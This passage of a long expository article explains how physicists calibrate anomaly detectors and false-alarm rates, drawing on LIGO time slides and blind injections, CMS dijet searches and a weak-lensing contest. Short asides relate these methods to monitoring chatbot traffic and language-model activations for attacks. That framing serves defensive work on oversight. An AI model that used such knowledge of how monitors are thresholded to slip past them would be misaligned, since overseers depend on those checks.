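where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a peak in each detector during one coincidence window. More shifts reduce 1/R but have no effect on p₁ and p₂, because these reflect the limited number of peaks that each detector recorded. In an example with four months of data and a false-alarm rate of one in three years, 100 shifts give an error of about 30%, and no number of shifts can bring it below 2%. That example has similar rates in the two detectors. If one of them recorded a single peak in four months and the other two peaks a second, the error would stay at about 100% however many shifts one made.

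### From a false-alarm rate to an alert

Trevor, Cabourn Davies and colleagues (2026), in *PyCBC Live search for compact binary mergers*, describe two levels of alert in the fourth run. A candidate with a false-alarm rate below two a day triggered an automatic notice. A "significant" candidate also went to human reviewers. Several programs searched the same data, so with N programs running, each could label a candidate significant only if its false-alarm rate was at most one per N months. This kept the combined rate of significant false alarms to at most about one a month, which a small team can easily review.

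PyCBC Live also estimates p_astro, the probability that a candidate is real, from the expected rates of signals and noise with the candidate's properties:

p_astro / (1 − p_astro) = rate of signals / rate of noise

Astronomers estimate the signal rate from mergers found in earlier observing runs, adjusted for the detectors' current sensitivity. This is the base rate that a p-value leaves out. No measured rate exists for a kind of signal that nobody has seen before, so astronomers have to rely on a very low false-alarm rate instead.

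### Data-quality flags

LIGO's sensors also monitor the instruments and their surroundings. A program called iDQ uses such data to estimate when the main signal is likely to contain a glitch. In the fourth run, whenever iDQ reported a glitch with a false-alarm probability below 0.001, PyCBC Live flagged the period from one second before the glitch to one second after.

For the first two parts of the run, until January 2025, PyCBC Live discarded every peak in a flagged period. This veto removed many glitches, but a real signal arriving at the wrong moment would have gone with them. In the third part, the program kept those peaks and gave them less weight. It divided the templates into groups by duration and calculated a correction for each group:

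correction = (rate of peaks in flagged periods) / (overall rate of peaks)

Suppose a group of short templates normally produces 10 peaks an hour but produces 50 an hour in flagged periods. The correction is 5, so the program multiplies the usual noise rate for those templates by 5. Its ranking score is the logarithm of the signal rate minus the logarithm of the noise rate, so the correction lowers the score of a peak in a flagged period by log 5. A loud signal can still score high enough to be detected, though a marginal one probably can't. Templates that respond little to glitches may have a correction close to 1, which would barely change their scores.

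The program refitted its noise model every day to the previous 20 days of data. In a test with simulated signals, the new version detected 1,979 of 2,495 (79%) at a false-alarm rate below one per year, while the version used in the third run detected 51%. Trevor and colleagues made several other changes at the same time, so the softer treatment of flagged periods accounts for only part of the gain.

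### Searches for signals of unknown shape

Templates are of little use for signals that nobody can model well, such as the burst from a collapsing star, so burst searches look for extra energy that appears consistently in both detectors. Ghosh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging cross-detector parameter consistency measures to enhance sensitivities of gravitational wave searches*, explain that making so few assumptions about shape leaves these searches vulnerable to glitches. Glitches at different sites have different causes and therefore different shapes, so the researchers fit a simple merger model to each detector's data separately and lower an event's score if the fits disagree. For several artificial kinds of burst, this improved sensitivity by about 10 to 20% with the two LIGO detectors.

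Searches can also put the worst glitches in a separate class. The burst search that examined GW150914 sorted events into three classes and compared each candidate only with the background in its own class. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) reports that blip glitches fell mostly into one class, where they produced very high scores about once a century. The other two classes therefore had a much cleaner background.

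Abac and colleagues searched 126.4 days of data from the first part of the fourth run for bursts. They trained classifiers to tell time-shifted noise from simulated bursts with random shapes, and held out most of the time-shifted noise to measure the false-alarm rate. Apart from mergers that other searches had already reported, the best candidate had a false-alarm rate of one per 1.75 years. It appeared on 30 August 2023 at about 930 hertz. Environmental sensors showed no disturbance at either site that could explain it.

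Abac and colleagues did not claim it as a gravitational wave, and the probability of a false alarm supports that decision. In 126.4 days, a single analysis has an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm that significant. If the search's four analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 55%. The analyses overlap, so the true chance is somewhat lower. A second analysis also found the event, but with a false-alarm rate of about one every three weeks, and a third missed it.

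MADGRAV is closer to the anomaly detectors at CMS. Inguglia, Haigh and colleagues (2026), in *MADGRAV*, first trained an autoencoder on one-second images of LIGO noise, which show how much energy is present at each time and frequency. They then trained it further on noise with simulated black hole mergers added, using

loss = L_noise + 2 × max(0, 3 L_noise − L_signal)

where L_noise and L_signal are the average reconstruction errors for images without and with a merger. The second term disappears once the network reconstructs mergers at least three times worse than noise. MADGRAV is therefore not a search for signals of entirely unknown shape, and its knowledge of mergers turned out to be essential. After the first stage alone, the autoencoder flagged at most 3 of 136 known mergers. After both stages it flagged 83, at a threshold that let through the same fraction of noise.

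Further networks reject glitches, and a final score combines their outputs with the autoencoder's and a measure of agreement between the detectors. Fitting that score to the same noise later used as background could make the false-alarm rates look too low, because a model tends to classify the noise it was fitted to more accurately than new noise. Inguglia and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data into two halves made of alternating segments, then scoring the candidates and background in each half with a model fitted to the other. Time slides gave between 266 and 623 years of background for each half of an observing period.

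MADGRAV originally ranked each candidate by two scores and used whichever made it look more significant. This requires a trials factor of 2 if the scores are independent, but the measured value was about 1.9 because they were slightly correlated. The final version dropped one of the scores, but its way of counting background events was still too lenient. It counted a background event against a candidate only if the event scored higher than the candidate both overall and on one of the networks that reject glitches.

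To measure how much this mattered, Inguglia and colleagues treated every background event as a candidate. In 400 years of background, 400 events should receive a false-alarm rate below one a year. In the first part of the third run, 5.6 times that number did. In other periods, the ratio was between 1.4 and 4.6. They multiplied all their false-alarm rates by these factors, and one of 48 detections no longer qualified. The same check would work for any monitor with enough data known to be ordinary, and it can expose errors in a threshold that seems correct in theory.

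In 442.9 days of data, MADGRAV found 47 mergers with a corrected false-alarm rate below one a year, and noise alone should have produced about 0.6 such detections. All 47 were already in published catalogues, which list 269 confident detections for the same periods. MADGRAV missed GW190521, an unusually heavy merger, although a search that assumes little about a signal's shape should be good at finding such events. The autoencoder flagged it, but 175 background events in 405 years ranked higher, and the correction raised its false-alarm rate to 2.4 a year.

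Inguglia and colleagues trained MADGRAV on 36 hours of data per detector, all from the first part of the third run. They did not retrain it for later periods, but they did measure a new background for each one. An old model can thus remain usable after the detector changes, as long as someone measures the model's false-alarm rate again.

### Blind injections

Time slides measure false alarms but not recall, which requires injection tests. Astronomers usually run these on recorded data, much as collider physicists do. Tolley also describes tests in which an actuator pushes on a detector's mirror to imitate a passing wave. These hardware injections are more realistic but rare, because they spoil the data for a real search.

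In a blind injection, the people analysing the data don't know that the signal is artificial. The best-known example took place in September 2010, five years before the first real detection, when a small group secretly injected a signal into the LIGO and Virgo detectors. Other members of the two collaborations knew this might happen during the run, but not when. Their software soon picked up what looked like a merger, and they nicknamed it the "Big Dog" because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major.

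The teams spent about six months on the event. They estimated its false-alarm rate at one in 7,000 years, concluded that they had good evidence for a gravitational wave, and prepared a paper announcing it. In March 2011 the leaders opened a sealed envelope at a collaboration meeting and revealed that the signal was an injection.

The exercise tested things that can't be tested by adding signals to a file, including whether several hundred people could agree on what evidence was sufficient. It also made everyone take strong candidates seriously, since any of them might be real. But recall can't be estimated well from one loud signal, and this one imitated a merger, which the searches were designed to find. A company could test its reviewers similarly by secretly adding known harmful conversations to a chatbot's traffic.

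### When time slides give the wrong answer

Time slides require the noise in the two detectors to be independent. A magnetic pulse from a distant lightning strike, for example, could disturb both detectors within a few milliseconds of each other and produce a coincidence in the real data. Shifting one detector's data would separate the two disturbances, so the background would not include this kind of coincidence. The estimated false-alarm rate would then be too low, and more shifts would not correct it. Astronomers guard against this by checking magnetic and vibration sensors at each site, as Abac and colleagues did for their best candidate. The distance between the sites also helps, since most local disturbances affect only one of them.

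The noise must also be reasonably stable over the period used. If calm and stormy days are equally common, and both sites have 10 glitches an hour on calm days and 30 on the same stormy days, the real rate of accidental pairs is proportional to the average of 10² and 30², which is 500. Time shifts of many days pair calm periods with stormy ones as often as they pair similar periods, so they give 20 × 20, or 400, and underestimate the rate by a fifth. The error for a particular day can be much larger, since the true figure on a stormy day is 900, more than twice the estimate.

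A shorter window follows such changes better but contains fewer glitches. Ashton and colleagues expect the glitch rate to vary over tens of minutes, as the instrument's alignment and temperature change. But at one glitch a minute, measuring the rate to within 10% takes 100 minutes. PyCBC Live uses a 5-hour window as a compromise. Nitz and colleagues tested it on separate 5-hour sections from 14.8 days of the first observing run. In nearly all of them, the score corresponding to one false alarm in two months lay between 8.55 and 8.75. The two exceptions were a section with a disturbance across a wide range of frequencies and one that contained a very loud gravitational wave.

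The loud wave was a problem because a time slide breaks up real signals without removing them. The Hanford recording of a signal can pair with ordinary noise from Livingston and produce a high-scoring background event. This raises the estimated false-alarm rate, so the estimate usually errs on the side of caution, as a conformal p-value does when the calibration data contain high-scoring anomalies. Nitz and colleagues keep these events to avoid bias. Inguglia and colleagues remove them, and report that one of their 47 detections would otherwise fail to meet the threshold of one false alarm a year.

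When only one LIGO detector is running, time slides are impossible. PyCBC Live then fits an exponential curve to the number of peaks at each score over the previous 20 days and extends it to scores higher than any that noise has yet produced. The estimate depends on the curve still holding at those scores, where there are no data to check it. In the fourth run, the program used this method only for mergers involving a neutron star, and it found 19% of the simulated signals from times when one detector was running, compared with 79% when two were. The restriction to neutron stars probably explains part of the difference. A chatbot monitor usually has one stream of traffic, so it would have to extrapolate from past data in much the same way unless something can take the place of the second detector.

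## How the CMS dijet search tests whether unusual events are a discovery

CMS has no second detector whose data physicists could shift in time. In one search for new particles, they instead estimated the background from other events in the same data (CMS Collaboration, 2024, *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*). Unlike the real-time trigger, the search used stored data, so physicists could retrain and rerun their anomaly detectors as often as needed.

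The search looks for a hypothetical heavy particle, A, that decays into two lighter particles, B and C, each of which decays into quarks. B and C move so fast that the products of each merge into a single jet. Such a jet contains two or more narrower sprays, or "prongs", whereas an ordinary QCD jet usually has one. Physicists calculate the dijet mass from the two jets, and it equals the mass of A if A produced both jets. The search uses data from 2016 to 2018 and covers masses from 1.8 to 6 TeV, or about 1,900 to 6,400 times the mass of a proton.

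Ordinary collisions give a distribution of dijet masses that falls smoothly. A new particle would add a narrow bump, but QCD jets are so common that they might hide it. An anomaly detector therefore first selects a small share of events with unusual jets, and physicists then look for a bump in the dijet masses of those events.

### From a score to a bump

Suppose that 10,000 background events and 100 signal events have masses near that of A. Chance moves the background count by about √10,000, or 100, so the signal amounts to an excess of one standard deviation, or 1 sigma. If a selection keeps 1% of the background and 50% of the signal, 100 background events and 50 signal events remain. Chance now moves the background by about 10, and the excess is 5 sigma. In general, the selection multiplies the significance by

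recall / √(false positive rate)

Vami describes every method as keeping the 1% most anomalous events, but the CMS Collaboration reports that one method keeps 10% and two others keep between 1% and 5%, depending on the mass. There are fewer events at high masses, so a stricter selection there would leave too few to fit.

Physicists then fit a smooth curve to the number of selected events N at each mass m:

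dN/dm = P₀ (1 − x)^P₁ / x^(P₂ + P₃ log x + P₄ log² x)

where x is m divided by the collision energy of 13 TeV. No theory supplies the values of P₀ to P₄. The data determine them, and P₃ and P₄ stay at zero unless they clearly improve the fit. The significance of a bump depends on how much better the data fit this curve plus a bump than the curve alone. When CMS generated simulated data from a different smooth formula and fitted them with this one, the estimated signal was off by less than 1 sigma, and usually by less than half of that.

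Physicists estimate the background from the fit, so they don't need to know how often ordinary events reach a given anomaly score. However, the result applies to an excess of events rather than to any single event. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) proposes also calibrating the score, using events at neighbouring masses as the reference sample.

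The method fails if the selection itself creates a bump. Physicists call this "sculpting", and much of the work in designing the five detectors went into preventing it.

### Five ways to obtain a background

VAE-QR trains a variational autoencoder on background jets from a control region, a set of events whose two jets lie at angles that a decay of A would rarely produce. The autoencoder's input is the momenta of the 100 most energetic particles in each jet. An event's score is the lower of its two jets' scores, so an event scores high only if both jets look unusual.

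High-mass events are rare in the training data, so the autoencoder gives them high scores whatever their jets look like. A fixed threshold would keep a larger share of events at high mass and change the shape of the curve. CMS used quantile regression (the "QR" in the name), training a second network to find the threshold that 10% of events exceed at each mass. The CMS Collaboration (2025) explains in *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* that it split the data so that no event was used to set its own threshold. Otherwise a real signal could have raised the threshold at its own mass and been partly hidden.

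CWoLa Hunting, short for "classification without labels", takes its background from sidebands, the ranges of mass on either side of a chosen window. A classifier learns to tell events in the window from events in the sidebands. If a fraction f of the events in the window are signal, the density of jet properties x there is

p_window(x) = (1 − f) p_background(x) + f p_signal(x)

Dividing by the background density gives

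p_window(x) / p_background(x) = (1 − f) + f p_signal(x) / p_background(x)

The left side is what an ideal classifier learns from the two samples. It rises whenever the ratio of signal to background on the right rises, so both rank events in the same order. The classifier can therefore learn to recognise a signal without labelled examples. If the window contains no signal, f is zero and the classifier learns only chance differences between the samples.

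The argument holds only if background jets in the window look like those in the sidebands. But jets at higher dijet masses have more momentum, and a classifier could use that difference to tell window jets from sideband jets. It would then select ordinary events from the window and create a false bump. CMS reduced this effect by weighting jets so that the two samples had the same momentum distribution. Without the weights, the method strongly distorted the mass curve in simulation. CMS repeated the training in 12 overlapping windows because the mass of A was unknown.

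Tag N' Train (TNT) assumes that both jets from a new particle are unusual, and uses this to make the two samples more different. An autoencoder scores one jet in each event. If its score is in the top 20% for the window, the other jet goes into the sample that may contain signal. If its score is in the bottom 40%, or the event is in a sideband, the other jet goes into the background sample. In QCD events, one jet's score is only weakly related to the other jet's features, so this sorting mainly increases the share of signal in the first sample.

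CATHODE handles jet properties that change with mass. It trains a generative model on all events outside the window to learn how their distribution depends on mass. The model interpolates this distribution into the window and generates four artificial background events for every real event there. A classifier then learns to tell the real events from the artificial ones. A variant, CATHODE-b, adds a score for whether a jet contains a bottom quark. This variant does better on signals with bottom quarks. It usually does worse on other signals because the score is uninformative there and gives the classifier more noise to learn.

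QUAK uses a loose prior, a broad guess about what a new particle might look like. Six generative models learn from simulated signals, grouped by the masses of B and C, and a seventh learns from simulated background. QUAK favours events that are improbable as background and probable as signal, which helps exclude anomalies caused by faulty event reconstruction. When CMS removed a signal from the prior, QUAK's sensitivity to that signal fell by about 30%.

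### Training and testing on the same events

CWoLa Hunting, TNT and CATHODE train on the same data that physicists then search for a signal. A classifier can therefore learn to select a chance cluster of events, which then looks like a discovery. Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025), in *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, measured this effect on data with no signal. Training and testing a classifier on the same events gave p-values that were far too small. Training on half the data and testing on the other half gave correct p-values, but the classifier was less sensitive to real signals because it had fewer events to learn from.

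CMS used a compromise called k-folding. It divided the data into five parts, trained on four, selected events from the fifth, and repeated this for each part. Hein and colleagues find that k-folding keeps most of the sensitivity, though some classifiers still give p-values that are slightly too small. This can happen because a large chance excess tends to appear in several parts at once, so a classifier can learn it from four parts and find it again in the fifth.

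CMS also ran the whole analysis on simulated background and on the control region, and no method produced a significant false excess. These checks would expose a large error, but a few runs can't confirm a false-alarm probability of 3 in 10 million.

### Recovering artificial signals

For its injection tests, CMS built a simulated dataset about a fifth the size of the real one. CMS added a signal at various strengths and repeated the full analysis, including the training, each time. The baseline was an "inclusive" search, which fits the same kind of curve to all the events without selecting unusual jets.

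Every anomaly detection method was more sensitive than the inclusive search to both test signals, one with two-pronged jets and one with three-pronged jets. None was as sensitive as a version of QUAK whose prior consisted only of the injected signal. A conventional selection designed for two-pronged jets improved the search for the two-pronged signal but did worse than no selection on the three-pronged one, and the reverse was true of a selection for three-pronged jets.

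The largest gain was for a particle whose decays give two six-pronged jets. The best anomaly detection method could discover it at a cross section (a measure of how often collisions produce the particle) 6.4 times smaller than the inclusive search would need, and 2.9 times smaller than the selection for three-pronged jets would need. Across four kinds of signal, the gain over the best conventional alternative was a factor of 2.1 to 2.9, which is probably a fairer summary than 6.4.

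The methods did poorly when only one jet was unusual. For a 3 TeV particle that decays into an ordinary quark and a new particle, the best method's expected limits were two to three times weaker than those of the inclusive search. B and C can also be so light, and therefore so fast, that the two prongs of each jet merge and the jet looks ordinary. In both cases the selection discards much of the signal along with the background. For the one test signal that CMS had already searched for specifically, the earlier search set significantly tighter limits, though Vami calls the sensitivity lost by searching more generally "modest".

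Recall also varied between methods. At a false positive rate of 1%, CATHODE kept half of the two-pronged signal, as in the example above, and multiplied its significance by 5. VAE-QR kept 12% and multiplied the significance by only 1.2. For the three methods that learn from the window, recall also depends on the amount of signal. They keep 20% to 50% of the signal when there is plenty of it, but when there is almost none they select events nearly at random and keep 1% to 5%. They can therefore find a new kind of event only if it occurs often enough to learn from, and would miss a single decay of A.

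### What CMS found

The search found no new particle. The largest excesses were:

| Method | Largest local significance | p-value | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATHODE-b | 2.9 sigma | 0.0019 | 2.3 TeV |
| QUAK | 2.6 sigma | 0.005 | 4.7 TeV |
| VAE-QR | 2.3 sigma | 0.011 | 4.9 TeV |
| CATHODE | 2.2 sigma | 0.014 | 2.3 TeV |
| TNT and CWoLa Hunting | 1.5 sigma or less | 0.07 or more | not given |

CATHODE and CATHODE-b both found their largest excess at 2.3 TeV, but they share a procedure and most of their inputs, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

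These significances are local, meaning that each p-value gives the chance of so large an excess at one mass chosen in advance. The global p-value is the chance of such an excess anywhere in the search. As an illustration, suppose that CMS had looked in 25 independent windows. The chance that at least one would show an excess of 2.9 sigma is

1 − (1 − 0.0019)²⁵ ≈ 4.6%

which corresponds to about 1.7 sigma. CMS also looked with several methods. If all six rows of results (counting TNT and CWoLa Hunting separately) were independent, there would be 150 windows and the chance would be about 25%. The methods overlap, so in this illustration the true figure lies somewhere in between.

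A real search has no fixed set of separate windows, because a bump can appear at any mass. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (2010) gives an approximation that physicists often use:

trials factor ≈ 1 + N √(π/2) Z

Here Z is the local significance in sigma and N is roughly the number of independent regions in the range. With N = 5.58, the trials factor is 22 at 3 sigma and 36 at 5 sigma. It grows with Z because physicists can shift the bump to the mass where it best fits a fluctuation. When ATLAS discovered the Higgs boson, a trials factor of about 100 reduced the local significance of 5.9 sigma to a global significance of 5.1 sigma. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a trials factor of about 300 for a search for gamma-ray lines from clusters of galaxies.

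*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) points out that this formula doesn't cover many scores based on machine learning. Physicists can instead run the entire analysis on many simulated datasets without a signal and count how often it finds an equally large excess. This takes a lot of computation if every run requires retraining the classifiers.

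How much to count as "elsewhere" is also partly a matter of judgment. A student may count only the masses in one analysis, while the head of an experiment could count hundreds of analyses, so a 3-sigma excess that looks striking to the student can look ordinary to the head of the experiment. Grosso and colleagues recommend stating what every global p-value covers. Engineers who watch a chatbot for unusual activity would face a similar choice, such as whether to count one topic on one day or every topic over a year.

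### The five-sigma convention

By convention, particle physicists call a 3-sigma excess "evidence" and a 5-sigma excess a "discovery". Lyons (2013) notes in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* that journals are very reluctant to let authors use the word "discovery" for anything weaker. None of the CMS excesses reached 3 sigma.

The 5-sigma convention goes back to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance produces a 4-sigma excess about once in 32,000 tries, so physicists could expect about three false ones every year, compared with one every 35 years at 5 sigma. People were also bad at judging bumps by eye. One program hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. The first experimenter to use it picked out two simulated histograms as significant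 and dismissed his own.

One objection to the convention is that it ignores how plausible a claim is. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) criticises it as a "one-size-fits-all" rule that conflicts with the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* (2014) suggests requiring less evidence for an expected result, such as single top quark production, than for a surprising one, such as the detection of a new kind of neutrino.

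The high threshold also leaves some room for systematic errors, such as a faulty instrument or a wrong background curve. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) gives this as one reason for the threshold, since experimenters may be unsure of the statistical model behind the significance they report. If a systematic error dominates the uncertainty and is twice as large as they think, a 6-sigma result is really a 3-sigma one. But no threshold can exclude a large error, and a stricter one would not have fixed the timing fault that led OPERA to report faster-than-light neutrinos.

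Physicists usually apply the threshold to the local significance. Grosso and colleagues would apply it to the global significance, so that searches over wide and narrow ranges meet the same standard. They also regard anomaly detection as a way to screen data, not to make discoveries. An anomaly would give physicists a specific signal to look for in independent data, and that second search would have to reach 5 sigma.

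Physicists set this high threshold because a false discovery can misdirect a whole field for years, whereas they can still find a missed particle later with more data. For an AI monitor, missing an attack is often worse than raising a false alarm, because a missed attack may do serious harm, while a false alarm may take a reviewer only a few minutes.

### Finding the top quark without labels

Since the search found nothing new, CMS tested the approach on a known particle. No known particle decays in quite the way the search assumes, so CMS adapted the method to look for pairs of top quarks in real data. Such pairs made up about 1% of the events near the top quark's mass.

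The researchers randomly labelled the two jets in each event J1 and J2. They defined a window in the mass of J1 and trained a classifier to use the properties of J2 to distinguish events inside the window from events outside it. They then kept the 0.1% of events with the most anomalous J2 and examined the distribution of J1's mass. In QCD events the two jets are largely unrelated, so selecting on J2 shouldn't create a bump in the mass of J1.

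The method found top quarks in two of the three windows. They stood out at more than 10 sigma, by a simple estimate, with windows of 105 to 220 GeV and 145 to 250 GeV (a thousand GeV is one TeV). With a window of 65 to 150 GeV, which misses the main peak, the classifier did not learn to recognise them. The best classifier improved the significance by only about 15% less than one trained on labelled simulations. The test was easier than a real search because the researchers knew roughly where to put the windows, but they did not use the labels in training.

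### Working out what an anomaly is

A high score doesn't show what is unusual about an event. To find out, CMS used permutation feature importance, which measures how much a classifier relies on each input. The researchers took the 1% of events with the highest scores, replaced one property of each jet with the value from a randomly chosen event, and recorded how much the score changed. They averaged the change over 100 repetitions and did the same for every other property.

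Three properties mattered most: the jet's mass, its score for containing a bottom quark, and a ratio called τ₃₂, which is low when a jet has three prongs. The researchers then compared the highest-scoring jets with all the jets in the same window. The highest-scoring jets had three prongs, showed signs of a bottom quark and had masses that peaked at about 190 GeV. Vami gives the peak as 173 GeV, close to the accepted mass of the top quark, but the 190 GeV figure comes from the CMS Collaboration, which notes that it had not calibrated the jet mass. Even without that calibration, a physicist who had never heard of the top quark would have known from these properties what to look for next.

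The comparison can't give precise measurements, because a classifier that has learned to recognise top quarks also selects the background jets that most resemble them. Feature importance also isn't much use for VAE-QR, because its inputs are the momenta of individual particles, and changing one of them reveals little about the jet as a whole. Engineers would probably have the same trouble with a monitor that scores a language model's activations, since a single activation rarely has an obvious meaning.

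## Weak-lensing maps that the training simulations do not cover

The CMS dijet search took its background from real collisions. Cosmologists can't do the same, because they have only one sky and don't know in advance what it should look like, so they train neural networks on simulated universes and apply them to real observations. If the real sky differs from every simulation, a network may still give a precise but wrong answer. Cosmologists therefore want a detector that flags maps on which they shouldn't trust the network.

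In weak gravitational lensing, matter between the Earth and distant galaxies bends the galaxies' light and slightly distorts their apparent shapes. Astronomers can learn little from one galaxy because they don't know its true shape, but the same matter distorts neighbouring galaxies in similar ways. They can therefore average over many galaxies to map all the matter along the line of sight, including dark matter. From the map, they estimate Ω_m, the share of the Universe's density that is matter, and S₈, which describes how strongly that matter clumps together. Estimates of S₈ from galaxy surveys currently differ from those based on observations of the early Universe. The difference may be a sign of new physics, but a flaw in the simulations could also produce one.

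### What the simulations include

*FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest on this problem. Its maps imitate observations by Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. The organisers chose 101 cosmological models, each with its own values of Ω_m and S₈, and made 256 maps for each, or 25,856 in all. Each map is 1,424 by 176 pixels.

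The maps include several known distortions. Black holes at the centres of galaxies heat and expel gas, which smooths out matter on small scales, and star formation also changes how matter is distributed. Two numbers describe these effects, and a third describes the error in the galaxies' estimated distances. All three vary from map to map, so that a network can learn to estimate Ω_m and S₈ whatever values these three take. A map with very strong black hole heating is therefore still in distribution, and a good detector has to accept it. It should flag only maps that no combination of Ω_m, S₈ and these three numbers can produce.

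In a second paper, subtitled *Dataset and Cosmological Inference Competition*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) report that each simulation took about 20,000 hours of processor time, or about two million hours for all 101 models. One group of entrants, the Transatlantic Dream Team, tried a faster method that produced 100,000 maps in five hours on 200 processors. These maps were supposed to represent the same kinds of universe as the contest's simulations, but a network trained on them gave badly wrong parameter estimates. Its score stayed below −20 on the contest's scale, where higher is better, while the team's best network reached 11.66.

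The team recovered by correcting the low-compute maps to look more like the contest's and then training further on the contest's own maps, and it finished second overall. Cosmologists can't train on maps of the real sky in the same way, because they don't know the true values of Ω_m and S₈. They also can't rely on the uncertainty that a network outputs with each estimate. The network learned to produce it from the simulations, so it may be far too small for a map unlike them.

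### Maps from undisclosed physics

In Phase 1 of the contest, which ended in November 2025, entrants estimated Ω_m and S₈ for new maps from the same simulation code. In Phase 2, some of the test maps are based on different physical assumptions, and entrants must give every map an anomaly score. They receive no examples of the anomalous maps and no description of how the organisers made them. This resembles the blind injections at LIGO, except that the entrants know that some of the maps are anomalous.

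Phase 1 had already shown that networks can perform worse on new maps even when the physical assumptions are the same. The organisers tested the leading entries on ten cosmological models absent from the training set. The Transatlantic Dream Team's score fell from 11.65 on familiar models to 10.99 on the new ones. Cmbagent, which relied heavily on AI agents, came first on the familiar models but was not among the leaders on the new ones. The team THUML called the maps from the new models "out-of-distribution", although the same code had produced them and the training maps. In Phase 2, the term refers to maps made under different physical assumptions.

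In Phase 2, a detector loses points for accepting a map with unfamiliar physics, even if that physics leaves a network's estimates of Ω_m and S₈ almost unchanged. Phase 2 therefore doesn't measure whether a detector can tell when an estimate is wrong. Researchers who work on weather and fluid models have tried to detect errors more directly by scoring the prediction along with the input.

### A score for low false positive rates

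The Phase 2 score is an average of recall at 100 false positive rates:

score = (1/100) Σ recall(FPRᵢ)

The 100 rates run from 0.001 to 0.05 and are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each is about 4% higher than the one before. This puts 59 of them below 0.01, compared with 19 if they were spaced linearly.

Dai and colleagues chose this range because it matches scientists' standards of evidence. A false positive rate of 0.05 corresponds to weak evidence and 0.001 to roughly 3 sigma. Few cosmologists would use a detector at rates above 0.05, which make up 95% of the range covered by the ordinary area under the ROC curve.

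A detector can have a high area under the ROC curve but low recall at low false positive rates. Denario, a system of AI agents that carries out research and writes papers, built a detector for the same kind of map in *Robust Detection of Simulation Mismatch in Weak Lensing Maps with Conditional Scattering-Flows*. In the paper's own test, the detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.925, but its mean recall at false positive rates from 0.001 to 0.05 was only 0.149. Detectors that perform similarly overall can also differ at low false positive rates. *Learning to detect continuous gravitational waves* (2025) describes an earlier contest, with 1,219 teams, to detect black hole mergers. The winners were only marginally better than their nearest rivals overall, but substantially better at the lowest false positive rates.

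When a detector guesses at random, its recall equals its false positive rate, so its score is just the average of the 100 rates. On a continuous logarithmic scale from a to b, that average is

(b − a) / ln(b/a) = 0.049 / ln 50 ≈ 0.0125

The 100 separate points, including both ends of the range, average 0.0127. A perfect detector would score 1, and Dai and colleagues report 0.0128 for random scores. Chance in a finite test set could explain the small difference between 0.0127 and 0.0128.

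The score depends only on how a detector ranks the maps. The organisers know which test maps are ordinary, so they can find the threshold for each false positive rate. Entrants never have to show that a threshold chosen in advance would give the rate they expect. Gravitational-wave astronomers check this with time slides. For a real survey, cosmologists would have to set the threshold with simulated maps, but the detector is meant to test whether those simulations are realistic.

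A flaw in the simulations would also affect all of a real survey's maps at once, unlike those in the test set. The Hyper Suprime-Cam catalogue covers six fields and sorts galaxies into four distance ranges, which could give 24 maps of one universe. A small discrepancy might be convincing as a collective anomaly if it appeared in all of them. The contest uses one field and one distance range, and scores each map separately.

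Real maps also contain effects that the contest leaves out, such as blurring by the telescope and the tendency of neighbouring galaxies to line up. The contest maps have less noise than maps from current surveys, because the organisers matched the noise to upcoming surveys. A sensitive detector trained on the contest maps would probably flag a real Hyper Suprime-Cam map for its noise alone, so cosmologists would have to simulate that survey's noise and the missing effects before they could learn anything about physics from an alarm.

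### Why the best estimator was the worst detector

The organisers supplied three simple detectors as baselines. The most successful uses the power spectrum, a standard measure of how clumpy matter is on each scale. It works as follows:

1. Measure the power spectrum of the test map, and put the logarithm of its value in each range of scales into a list d.
2. For each cosmological model, compute the mean list μ and the covariance matrix C from its 256 training maps.
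3. Find the values of Ω_m and S₈ that best fit the test map.
4. Compute χ² = (d − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (d − μ), with μ and C taken at those best-fit values.
5. Find the fraction of training maps with a larger χ². This is the p-value, and the anomaly score is −p.

The χ² is a squared Mahalanobis distance computed from measured properties of a map rather than from a network's activations. Each model's 256 maps contain different amounts of the known distortions, so the test tolerates the changes those distortions commonly make to the power spectrum.

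Another baseline runs the same test, but the list d holds a neural network's estimates of Ω_m and S₈ from the whole map instead of the power spectrum. The last baseline is an autoencoder that compresses each map into eight numbers and rebuilds it. The organisers treat both unusually large and unusually small reconstruction errors as suspicious. A small error can be a warning sign because an anomalous map may be smoother than normal and so easier to rebuild.

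| Method | Parameter estimation score (Phase 1) | Detection score (Phase 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum with χ² test | 4.58 | 0.2143 |
| Autoencoder | not applicable | 0.1307 |
| Neural network with χ² test | 8.68 | 0.1053 |
| Random scores | not applicable | 0.0128 |

The neural network gave the best parameter estimates of any baseline and was the worst detector, though still about eight times better than chance. Dai and colleagues say entrants will need networks that learn a better representation of the data. The way the test works suggests that the present representation falls short because training removes any information in the map that doesn't help estimate Ω_m and S₈. This makes the estimates robust to the known distortions, but it can also remove signs of unfamiliar physics.

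The network reduces 250,624 pixels to two numbers, and the test then adjusts two parameters to match them. The network's χ² is therefore likely to be small for almost any map whose estimates fall within the range of the training models, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. The power spectrum has more values than the fit has parameters, so a poor match can show up as a large χ².

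Even the power spectrum misses nearly four-fifths of the anomalous maps, averaged over the 100 false positive rates. The organisers say that the networks do worse than the power spectrum on some of the several categories of anomalous map.

### Attempts to improve on the baselines

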